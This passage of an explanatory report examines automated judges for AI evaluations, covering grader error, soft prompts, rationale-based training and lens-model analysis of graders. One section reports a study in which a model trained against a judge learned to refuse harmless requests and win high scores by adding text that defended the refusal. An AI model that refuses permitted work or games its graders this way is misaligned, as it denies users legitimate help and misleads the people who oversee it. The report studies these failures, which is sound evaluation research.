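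However, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the latest release of HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, still scored HarmBench with two older graders, Llama 3.1 405B and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both models score each response on a five-point rubric, and the release reports the average. The paper counts a response as safe only if both models give it full marks, and 67% of HarmBench responses meet that standard. Under this rule, a response that should pass fails if either model scores it too harshly.

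Even a much better grader might not get far below an error of 0.098, because some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong labels and ambiguous questions leave little room for improvement on their benchmarks. Split votes have a similar effect on HarmBench. If the three people disagreed on 15% of the responses, a grader that always matched the majority and answered only 0 or 3 would miss by one point out of three on each of those responses, for an overall error of 0.05. Mazeika and colleagues give no figure for agreement between their annotators, so the real share of split votes is unknown.

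If 15% is about right, feedback could correct only half of GPT-4.1's error. A revised rubric that corrected half of those mistakes would lower the error from 0.098 to about 0.074. A team that tested the old and new rubrics on separate sets of 596 responses could barely tell this improvement from chance, so it should grade the same responses with both rubrics and compare the two grades for each response.

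## Training automated judges on labels or on reasons

The graders in RAND's experiment practised on responses that a model had written and scored. Human labels are better practice material, but a grader can't tell from a label such as "helped" why the response deserves it. Some annotators also write down their reasons. Recent experiments, mostly on tasks other than safety, show how much a judge can learn from labels alone and what reasons add.

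### What a bare label can teach

Few-shot prompting means putting labelled examples in a grader's prompt. The model has to infer the standard from the examples each time it grades. It can pick up the format and roughly how strict to be.

A soft prompt also goes in front of the text, but it consists of numbers instead of words. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. The developer adds *m* extra vectors that don't correspond to any word:

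(*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>m</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>)

The *e*s stand for the rubric and the response. Training adjusts only the *p*s, to reduce

loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the correct score)

Over thousands of cases, the *p*s can capture how strict the experts are, which end of the scale is good, and which cues go with which scores, but the result isn't a rule that anyone can read.

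The third way is to change the model's weights, often with the same loss. This adjusts far more numbers, so the grader can learn new distinctions, but also more shortcuts.

None of these methods can extract information that the labels don't contain. Suppose the 50 responses with working instructions are also the only ones that mention the recycle bin. A grader that checks for working instructions and one that checks for mentions of the recycle bin will give the same labels and have the same loss, so further training on these responses won't favour the right rule.

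*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on contrasting cases, mainly to reduce bias. It showed the judge the same answers in a different order, length or format, and trained it to prefer verdicts that ignored the change. Together with two other training stages, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human labels on a general test from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement was 75.7% without the contrast stage, so that stage added little on this measure.

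### Twenty examples for a drug-discovery judge

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tried few-shot prompting on a judge of ChatInvent, an AI assistant at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca. Five experts scored 30 answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant kept to its intended scope. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and the majority score became the ground truth. Granqvist and colleagues used 20 answers for tuning, and the final prompt for the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained eight of them. They tested the judge on the other ten:

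mean alignment = 1 − average |expert score − judge's score|

The judge's accuracy rose from 0.800 to 0.862. Ten answers with four scores each make 40 grades, so the judge's total error fell from 8 points (40 × 0.2) to about 5.5. That 2.5-point drop equals a net gain of five half-point corrections, but three changed grades could produce it if two of them moved by a full point.

The test may also have been too easy. The 30 questions came from a pool of 20 originals, each in five wordings, so at least ten are rewordings of others in the set. Granqvist and colleagues don't say whether they kept the wordings of a question together when they divided the set, so the judge may have seen near copies of its test cases.

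The starting figure is also puzzling. Over all 30 answers, the untuned judge differed from the experts on 16 of 120 grades, always by half a point, for a total error of 8 points and an alignment of 0.93. The ten test answers alone could have an error of 8 points only if all 16 disagreements were among them. More likely, the two analyses scored the judge differently, for example by using the majority of three runs in one and a single run in the other.

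The judge was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements about completeness. In four of them, it marked the answer down because a table lacked a column. In two of those four, an expert noted the same missing column in a comment but still rated the answer complete. These comments show that the judge read the table correctly but gave the missing column too much weight. From the labels alone, it might have seemed that the judge had misread the table.

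### Nearly ten thousand labels in a soft prompt

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues had far more labels for *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (2026). They used 9,615 turns from FairBotBench, the shopping-chatbot conversations also used to test PromptOps, and kept 1,941 turns for testing. They took the rounded average of the human ratings as the correct score. They trained 32 vectors for each criterion (bias, toxicity and personalisation) on each of four small open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

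The soft prompts improved agreement with people in all twelve combinations of model and criterion, but some untuned models had agreed with people very poorly. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for Llama 3.1 8B on toxicity.

| Instructions to the judge | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Short rubric | −0.539 |
| Short rubric, with the judge's scores reversed afterwards | 0.391 |
| The longer guideline that the annotators used | 0.644 |
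| Short rubric and trained soft prompt (average of three runs) | 0.752 |

A negative alpha means the judge disagreed with people more than chance would predict. The model had partly reversed the scale, on which 5 is polite and 1 is very toxic. Better instructions could therefore have provided most of the improvement. The thousands of labels added 0.108 to what the guideline achieved.

This is still a useful gain, and the soft prompts also did better than the guideline on bias and personalisation, where the guideline helped some models and hurt others. Janusko and colleagues didn't train a soft prompt together with the guideline, which might have worked better than either alone. Their main comparison is slightly too favourable to the soft prompts, because they trained each one from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test turns.

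The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three criteria. But the commercial models had only the short rubric, and Llama's results show how much that can lower a judge's agreement with people.

The researchers tested the toxicity prompts on a new kind of text, using 940 isolated statements from the hate speech dataset ToxiGen. Agreement rose for every model, to an alpha of 0.619 for the best version of Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the improvement may just come from correcting the direction of the scale, since three of the four untuned models had negative alphas on this dataset too. A comparison with the longer guideline would have helped settle this, but the researchers used only the short rubric on ToxiGen.

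Safety classifiers can also learn a new definition of harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), existing classifiers did poorly on 6,998 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.56% were harmful under the study's definition. Fine-tuning on that definition improved every classifier, but this result doesn't show whether they could apply it to an unfamiliar kind of response. *GLiGuard* (2026) tested its classifier on several outside benchmarks, but GPT-4.1 had supplied some of the training labels, so the results don't isolate the value of human labels.

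### Agreement among models and agreement with people

A team without human labels might use agreement between several models instead. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings by having three people and five LLM judges score each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

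| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |

On the last two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Random error can't explain this. If every rater applied the same standard with independent errors, the agreement between judges and people (last column) would be about √(0.357 × 0.356) = 0.36 for linguistic acceptability. The actual figure is 58% of that, which suggests that the judges' shared standard correlates with the people's at only about 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, the one criterion that Mukherjee and colleagues class as objective because raters can check it against the task's requirements.

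Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far a larger panel of automated judges would close the gap. They correlated each rater's scores with the average of two people's and expressed the result as an angle whose cosine is the correlation, so 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means none. On linguistic acceptability, a third person was at 64.4°, a typical single judge at 75.4° and the average of five judges at 67.6°. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gave 66.5°, still further from the two people's average than the third person was. On task quality, two judges were enough to do better than the third person.

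The researchers then used human labels to train judges on another benchmark, which covers medical advice in three Indian languages. The training and test sets had no questions in common.

| Version of the judge | Models | Correlation with people | Spread of scores, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.081 | 0.32 |
| Examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.122 | 0.62 |
| Changed weights | 3 | 0.129 | 1.07 |
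| Changed weights and examples in the prompt | 1 | 0.184 | 0.63 |

The original judges gave nearly every answer a similar score. After fine-tuning, their scores varied about as widely as people's did, but the correlation between the two rose by only 0.05. The judges had learned how often to give high and low scores, but not much about which answers deserved them. Training both the weights and the prompt gave the highest correlation, but the researchers tried this on only one model.

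These correlations are low even for subjective tasks. The labels may be part of the reason. The benchmark pools scores from 15 annotators without recording who gave each one, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed or how high a perfect judge would score.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

None of these measures shows whether a judge noticed what the people noticed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this with HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. The tasks are general conversation, programming, science and multilingual requests. The method has four steps:

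1. GPT-5 splits the expert's explanation into separate points and drops vague remarks and repetitions.
2. The judge lists five reasons, the most important first, and then chooses an answer.
3. Another model matches the judge's reasons with the expert's points. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark can't earn credit several times.
4. The score, called rationale consistency, is the share of the expert's points that the judge recovered, averaged over all cases.

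In one case, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred answer B, noting that answer A omitted the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but also that B left out the advice to play in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but mentioned none of these four points, instead citing B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, appealing emojis and clearly labelled options. The larger o3 counted the characters, chose B and mentioned three of the four points.

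A heading that describes the text as short is much like the apology in the cake response. It is a claim that the answer meets a requirement, and the judge accepts it without checking.

The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. The verdicts of o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Using a different model for the matching hardly changed the scores.

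A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are wrong, because experts don't write down every good reason. The comparison also lacks a human baseline, and a second expert might miss many of the first expert's reasons. If the first expert gave seven reasons, a list of five can match at most 71% of them. The differences between models are therefore easier to interpret than the 40% figure. A judge's written reasons may also not have determined its verdict, even though it writes them first.

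Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2019), but that paper used the term for a model that behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its hidden goal. Wang and colleagues do not test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive. Their o3-mini example shows a judge taking a shortcut, and "right for the wrong reasons" would describe it better.

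### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

They then trained judges to give the experts' reasons. For each case, the training method samples several judgements and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. With outcome-only training, the reward is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The new method multiplies this by a score for the reasons:

reward = verdict (0 or 1) × (1/*H*) Σ *P*<sub>k</sub>

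*H* is the number of points the expert made. The sum is over the judge's reasons that match one of these points, and *P*<sub>k</sub> is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the third and fourth matched instead, the score would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.21, so the judge scores higher when it lists the matching reasons first.

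Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict matters because a judge then gets no reward for good reasons if its verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues added the rewards instead, 16.5% of verdicts were inconsistent with the judge's reasons, compared with 0.9% under multiplication. Rewarding reasons alone also produced judges that contradicted themselves.

They trained two Qwen models each way, with the same data and procedure. The table shows accuracy in percent on two outside benchmarks.

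| Test | 14B, verdicts only | 14B, verdicts and reasons | 30B, verdicts only | 30B, verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The gains were large on JudgeBench, which requires knowledge and reasoning, but close to zero on safety. Outcome-only training already did well on safety, and HelpSteer3 isn't a safety dataset, so this doesn't show whether experts' reasons for calling responses harmful would help a safety grader.

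Outcome-only training made the judges' reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding reasons raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with outcome-only training and reached 0.25 when reasons were rewarded, so rewarding reasons mainly prevented a decline there. Outcome-only training also increased the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. Rewarding reasons almost eliminated this one-sided praise.

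During training, both methods earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts, so a team watching only that reward would have missed the difference between them. Before any training, 94% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence, but the judge recovered only a quarter of the experts' points. Specific reasons therefore aren't necessarily the ones experts care about.

This experiment is the closest parallel to the psychologists' comparison of correct answers with task information, but the reasons may not explain the whole gain. When every sampled verdict on a case is correct, outcome-only training gives them all the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from that case. The combined reward still ranks them, so the judge also learns from easy cases. Rewarding some unrelated quality of the judgements would show how much of the gain comes from the extra ranking and how much from the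 experts' points.

### When another model trains against the judge

Developers also use judges to train other models by rewarding responses that the judge scores highly. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement with a reference judge on a fixed set of responses predicts how well it withstands reward hacking. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the reference judge, so their ground truth came from a model rather than from people.

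Smaller judges were trained to predict the reference judge's scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Models were then trained against each judge, and the reference judge scored the models' responses.

| Judge | Alpha with the reference judge on fixed responses | Did the model trained against it end with high reference scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | No |
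| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.851 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning and scores | 0.859 | Yes |

The judge in the last row had lower agreement than both 14B judges, but it was the only one that led to high reference scores. The two 4B judges differed by less than 0.01 on the fixed test. So learning from the reference judge's reasoning made little difference on the fixed test but a large difference in training.

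The high scores weren't deserved. When Liu and colleagues read the responses of a Llama model trained against the last judge, they found that it had learned to decline harmless requests and get high scores by adding text that defended the refusal. The reference judge also scored these responses highly, and repeated changes to its prompt didn't fix this. The small judge had apparently learned the reference judge's weakness along with its reasoning.

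The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Wang and colleagues also trained a model against each of their judges and tested it on Arena-Hard. The model trained against the reasons-trained judge scored higher on creative writing, 69.1% against 62.0%. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the higher score could have come from better writing or from fooling GPT-4.1.

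A grader that only evaluates finished models faces less of this pressure. But the pressure returns if developers repeatedly change a model and keep the versions that score best, even if they never train on the scores directly. They should then recheck the grader against blind human labels for the latest version's responses.

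## What linear models of judgement miss

The lens model describes a grader's rule as a list of weights. An evaluator can show these weights to the grader as feedback, or apply them to new cases in place of the grader. Both uses assume that the weights describe how the grader decides, which is often accurate enough to be useful. But with the kind of rule that safety rubrics contain, a grader that makes no mistakes can appear careless, and two graders that disagree on half of the responses can have identical weights.

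### Replacing people with their own formula

Suppose a loan officer has judged 100 applications. An analyst finds the weighted sum of income, debts and other cues that best matches her judgements, and the bank uses this formula for the next 100. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The formula contains no knowledge that the officer lacks, but it always gives identical applications the same score, whereas she may score them differently.

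In lens model terms, the formula has her *G* and an *R*<sub>s</sub> of 1, so its correlation with the truth is *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub>, and its advantage over her is

advantage = *G* × *R*<sub>e</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>

Karelaia and Hogarth found that linear models of people's judgements had an average achievement (*G* × *R*<sub>e</sub>) of 0.64 across the studies they reviewed, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. The models' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. Perfect consistency would have raised the experts' achievement by about 0.09 (0.68 × 0.74 × (1 − 0.83), from their average *G*, *R*<sub>e</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub>). But a linear model also leaves out whatever the expert knows beyond the weighted sum. With the experts' average *C* of 0.17, that knowledge added about 0.06 to their achievement.

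The advantage was also smaller (0.05 versus 0.10) when judges had to find the cue values themselves, as safety graders do, than when researchers supplied them. A formula can't read a response, so somebody would still have to code the cues. An automated grader that gives the same verdict every time has no random inconsistency for a formula to remove.

An even simpler formula gives every cue the same weight. Karelaia and Hogarth cite Dawes and Corrigan (1974) for the view that equal weights are generally a good default, and Robyn Dawes argued for them again in a 1979 article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. The arithmetic supports this view as long as every cue is worth something. If two uncorrelated cues on the same scale have true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their plain sum has a correlation of 0.93 with the best weighted sum. Where the best formula achieves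 0.79, equal weights achieve 0.73. If one of the two cues is worthless, like the apology in the cake case, the plain sum's correlation with the best weighted sum drops to 0.71.

People may tend to weight cues equally too. Average achievement in the meta-analysis was 0.66 in tasks where the true weights were equal, and 0.51 in tasks where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people bring simple expectations to a task and do well when the task matches those expectations.

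### How large is the advantage?

Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy on the same cases that supplied the weights, and they note that only new cases provide a real test. The problem is worst with many cues and few cases. In one study that later reviews include, 18 psychologists and case managers used 17 cues to predict violence by 33 prison inmates. A regression on 17 columns of random numbers would explain about 53% of the variance in 33 judgements (17/32), so a high *R*<sub>s</sub> from such a study means very little.

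*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas, most of which were built to imitate individual judges. The formulas' average advantage over the judges was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.13. The article reports that the formulas did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but its tables show an advantage in 35, a difference of 0.00 in six and a disadvantage in 11. Two studies with students, one about marathon times and one about graduate school grades, account for nearly half of the average advantage.

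The advantage might depend on the kind of criterion that people have to match. Kaufmann and Wittmann found averages of 0.08 for objective facts, 0.07 for test scores and 0.03 for subjective criteria such as another physician's judgement. The last group is the closest to safety evaluations that use expert labels. However, it contains only four tasks, and its confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so we can't conclude that formulas do worse there.

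Measurement error complicates all of these figures. If a physician rates the same patients twice and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.73, her ratings can't track anything perfectly. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the judgements × reliability of the truth)

If the truth is measured without error, an observed correlation of 0.40 is corrected to 0.40 / √0.73 = 0.47. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, applied corrections of this kind to 31 studies. Where they had no reliability figure for a field, they assumed 0.90.

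| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (*G*) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (*R*<sub>s</sub>) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (*R*<sub>e</sub>) | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Using these corrected values, Kaufmann and Wittmann report an advantage of 0.23 for the formulas instead of 0.07. But this seems to compare the formulas' corrected accuracy with people's uncorrected achievement. The formulas' corrected accuracy is 0.77 × 0.81 = 0.62. Subtracting people's corrected achievement of 0.45 leaves 0.17, while subtracting the uncorrected 0.39 leaves 0.23. The second calculation also reproduces the published figures for medicine, education and psychology.

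The correction to *G* is doubtful because *G* compares two formulas that have already removed most of the judge's random error. A team that replaces its graders with a formula has to work with the labels it has, so its gain would probably be closer to the uncorrected 0.07.

### A rule with two conditions

In a weighted sum, each cue adds the same amount whatever the other cues are. Many safety rubrics don't work like this, which is probably why weighted sub-criteria did badly on HarmBench.

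Suppose a rubric calls a response harmful only if it complies with the request and contains usable detail. A response that gives exact steps for some other, harmless job has detail but doesn't comply. One that says "Sure, just get rid of it" complies without detail. If the four combinations are equally common, linear regression gives this formula:

score = −0.25 + 0.5 × complies + 0.5 × detail

| Response | True label | Linear score | Leftover |
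|---|---|---|---|
| Neither complies nor has detail | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Complies without detail | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Has detail but doesn't comply | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Complies with detail | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The labels have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The best linear model's residuals have a variance of 0.0625, a third of that, so the model explains two thirds of the variance and *R*<sub>e</sub> is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

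A grader that follows the rubric perfectly produces the same labels, so it also has the same weights and the same leftovers. *G* is 1, *R*<sub>s</sub> is 0.82 and *C* is 1:

*r*<sub>a</sub> = 1 × 0.82 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.67 + 0.33 = 1

The grader makes no mistakes, but its consistency of 0.82 makes it look as though it does. A report of its weights would read something like "You give compliance and detail equal weight, which is exactly right, but you apply your rule inconsistently." If the grader acts on this feedback, it will start giving half marks to responses that meet only one condition. Its consistency will rise to 1, its achievement will fall to 0.82, and it will report an average harm score of 50% when the true rate is 25%.

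A grader that misreads the rubric and calls a response harmful if it meets *either* condition would wrongly flag half of all responses. Regression on its labels gives a different constant but the same two weights, so this grader would receive an identical report.

| Grader | Weights | *G* | *R*<sub>s</sub> | *C* | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both conditions (correct) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
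| Requires either condition | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Linear copy of the correct grader | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | none | 0.82 |

Only *C* distinguishes the two graders, and many lens model papers leave it out. Karelaia and Hogarth treated a missing *C* as zero. That is reasonable for experiments in which the researchers generated the correct answers from a weighted sum plus noise, but the harmfulness of a response isn't determined by such a formula.

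The example is deliberately unfavourable to linear models. If compliance and detail usually occur together, with 40% of responses having both, 40% neither, 10% only compliance and 10% only detail, a weighted sum explains 83% of the variance. Labelling responses as harmful when their score is above 0.5 also reproduces the rubric exactly. The linear model could therefore replace the grader if the evaluation needs only yes-or-no labels, although its weights would still be a poor explanation of the rule.

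A linear model with a cut-off also fails to capture some rules. In the office with the archive folder that erases its contents, testers might ask "Will the recipe be erased there?" or "Will the recipe be safe there?" Answering yes to the first question or no to the second tells the user how to get rid of the recipe. If all four combinations of question and answer are equally common, a "yes" reveals the method half the time, and so does a "no". Regression then gives the question and the answer weights of zero, so a grader that labels every case correctly appears to ignore both.

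The analyst can fix the model by adding a cue for the combination, such as "complies and has detail", but has to think of it first. Ten cues make 45 pairs, too many to estimate from 50 labelled responses. An easier check is to give the grader the same responses twice, which shows whether it really is inconsistent. Another is to read the responses where the model's prediction was furthest from the grader's score. If these are all of similar kinds, the model may be missing a condition, because carelessness would scatter the errors.

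### Weights that change when the rule doesn't

Overlapping cues make the weights harder to estimate, even when the true rule is a weighted sum. Regression separates the effects of two cues using cases where they differ. If the cues have a correlation of *r*, the uncertainty of each weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²), which is 2.3 when *r* is 0.9. An uncertainty of ±0.18 would become about ±0.41. An analyst could tell a grader in March that it relies mainly on numbered steps and in April that it relies mainly on file paths, though the grader's rule hasn't changed. The formula's predictions would hardly change either, so the uncertainty in the weights matters much more for feedback than for bootstrapping.

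People also switch between cues that usually go together. One grader might look for numbered steps and check for a file path only if there are none. Brunswik called this substitution "vicarious functioning" and thought it central to how people judge. Regression estimates one set of weights for all cases, so it would give both cues some weight even though the grader never adds them together. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the method doesn't capture this switching.

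It may have affected their own results. After they adjusted for the number of cues and how predictable the task was, *G* was lower in tasks with overlapping cues. This may be because people match the truth less well in such tasks, or because *G* describes their judgement less well.

A cue that the analyst left out can also make a grader look inconsistent. For instance, a human grader may notice that a response names a real product, which may be a good sign of usable detail. Average *C* was 0.13 in studies where judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 where researchers supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that judges were using information missing from the researchers' models. If a grader relies on such a cue, advising more consistency would mean advising the grader to ignore useful information.

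### How much a high *G* proves

Castellan argued that mathematical constraints make values of *G* hard to interpret, which bears on the claim that people usually know roughly the right rule. Karelaia and Hogarth reply that they found little evidence of this problem in their data. They suggest this may be because many of the experiments used artificial tasks with uncorrelated cues, where the weights are less ambiguous, and because most had only two or three cues. They add that *G* was lower with more than three cues (0.71, compared with 0.88) and in field studies.

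Uncorrelated cues make the weights easier to estimate, but a high *G* is still weak evidence of good judgement. The grader that flagged half of all responses wrongly had a *G* of 1. Suppose two uncorrelated cues have true weights drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a student's weights are drawn the same way. The student knows only that both cues count in favour, yet *G* will average 0.84, close to the 0.88 average in the two-cue studies. In real tasks the weights aren't random and some cues count against, so this isn't a fair baseline for every study, but it shows that a *G* of 0.88 can reflect very little knowledge of the weights.

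The lens model also treats all errors of the same size alike. Karelaia and Hogarth note that its correlations imply a symmetric penalty on squared errors, which may be wrong outside the laboratory. For example, two graders might judge the same 1,000 responses, half of them harmful. One misses 100 harmful responses and raises no false alarms, while the other catches every harmful response but flags 100 harmless ones. Both have an achievement of 0.82, so distinguishing them requires sensitivity and specificity.

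### Fitting weights to language models

Researchers have started to use this kind of analysis on language models. Weller and Barkett (*Whose Alignment?*, 2026) fitted weights to the past decisions of a court and a bank, and to LLMs' decisions on the same cases. They wanted to know whether a model that reaches the same conclusions as an organisation also gives the same weight to each of the organisation's reasons. Neither task involved grading another model's output, but the method would work for graders too.

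They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of cues into the probability of a decision, with a "ridge" penalty that keeps weights small and steadies them when cues overlap. They didn't use the full lens model equation. Instead they compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity:

cosine = Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>² × Σ *m*<sub>i</sub>²)

where *b*<sub>i</sub> is the organisation's weight on cue *i* and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the model's. A value of 1 means that the weights are in the same proportions, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposed. With uncorrelated cues on the same scale and a linear model, this is the same as *G*. With overlapping cues it can be very different. If two cues have a correlation of 0.9 and the organisation uses only one while the model uses only the other, the cosine is 0, though their scores have a correlation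 of 0.9.

The court cases were 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each one for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delays and access to a lawyer. Given one case with a violation and one without, the linear model of the court's decisions ranked them correctly 71% of the time, so its weights leave out much of the court's reasoning.

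Ten LLMs decided the same cases, and their cosine similarity with the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. The top model is also the one that coded the cues, and a codebook filled in by a model may suit that model's way of reading a case. Weller and Barkett then tried two kinds of feedback:

- **The court's weights.** The prompt described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, which is task information. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the rise was statistically significant for three. GPT-5.4-nano gained 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.68.
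- **The differences between the model's weights and the court's.** The prompt also told the model to correct itself, so this mixes cognitive information with task information. Similarity rose for six of the ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been close to the court, lost 0.35.

Across the ten models and three conditions, similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.85. This suggests that following the court's weights helped models predict its decisions, though the 30 results come from only ten models. The court's weights also seem to come from the same 1,000 cases that the models then decided. Weller and Barkett propose using held-out decisions in a future benchmark.

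The bank's decisions were harder to match. Five models classified applicants from a German credit dataset as good or bad risks, using 20 cues. On a balanced set of 600 applicants, they were right 44% to 54% of the time, which is about chance, while a formula fitted to the bank's decisions reached 71.5%. Telling the models the bank's weights moved all of them closer to the bank, but no cosine rose above 0.21. Feedback on each model's own deviations helped two models and hurt two. The fifth, Grok 4.1 Fast, was told that it was approving too few applicants, and its approval rate went from 37.5% to 99.5%.

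The models adopted the bank's emphasis on loan duration and the applicant's current account, but not its reliance on personal status and sex or on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett can't say whether this reflects safety training or a general difficulty in adopting a given set of weights. Either way, an evaluator who gives a grader the weights behind past human labels may also pass on the labellers' prejudices, so a higher similarity wouldn't always be an improvement.

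Asking a model how much weight it gives each cue is no substitute for measuring those weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the cue's share of the weights fitted to its decisions fell from 0.15 to 0.03 once the model had the bank's policy.

Weller and Barkett go too far in calling the fitted weights "the behavioral ground truth". They concede in their limitations that the method misses uncoded cues and interactions between cues. The method predicted the models' credit decisions well, ranking a randomly chosen approval above a randomly chosen refusal more than 90% of the time, but that doesn't establish that the models add up cues. In the two-condition case, a weighted sum ranks every harmful response above every harmless one whether the grader requires both conditions or either one, and the cosine similarity between those two graders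 is 1.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how strict a decision-maker is, because it compares only the weights on the cues. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the balanced set and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, but their similarities with the bank were practically the same, at 0.03 and −0.03.

### Strictness and shared mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses "decision models" to mean classifiers that read the full text and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing anything. One is Jev, whose maker doesn't disclose its training data. The other is Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Neither is a linear model of a judge, so the study provides no evidence for or against bootstrapping. It does show two kinds of error that an analysis of weights would not reveal, on material such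 as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

Linear models of judgement miss constant bias, because neither a correlation nor a weight shows whether one grader is consistently stricter than another. On six of the seven sets of items with graded scales, Jev and all three main LLM judges gave lower average scores than people did. The gap was largest for essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, while both versions of Jev and all three LLMs each put at most 4.2% there. Jev's main version exactly matched the human score 13.4% of the time and the LLMs between 14.1% and 29.8%, compared with 51.4% for one human rater against the others.

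How strict a grader appears also depends on how researchers combine the human scores. Nearly half of the essay labels came from averages halfway between two levels, which Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up. The Decider was too strict by 0.46 levels when compared with the resulting labels and by 0.23 levels when compared with the unrounded averages. It showed almost no bias when compared with labels rounded down.

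Jev shares the other kind of error with LLMs. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the 84 mistakes on graded scales about which Jev was most confident with the answers of the three LLMs. The LLMs had given the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their mistakes had been independent given the criterion and the correct score, about 50% of the verdicts would have matched.

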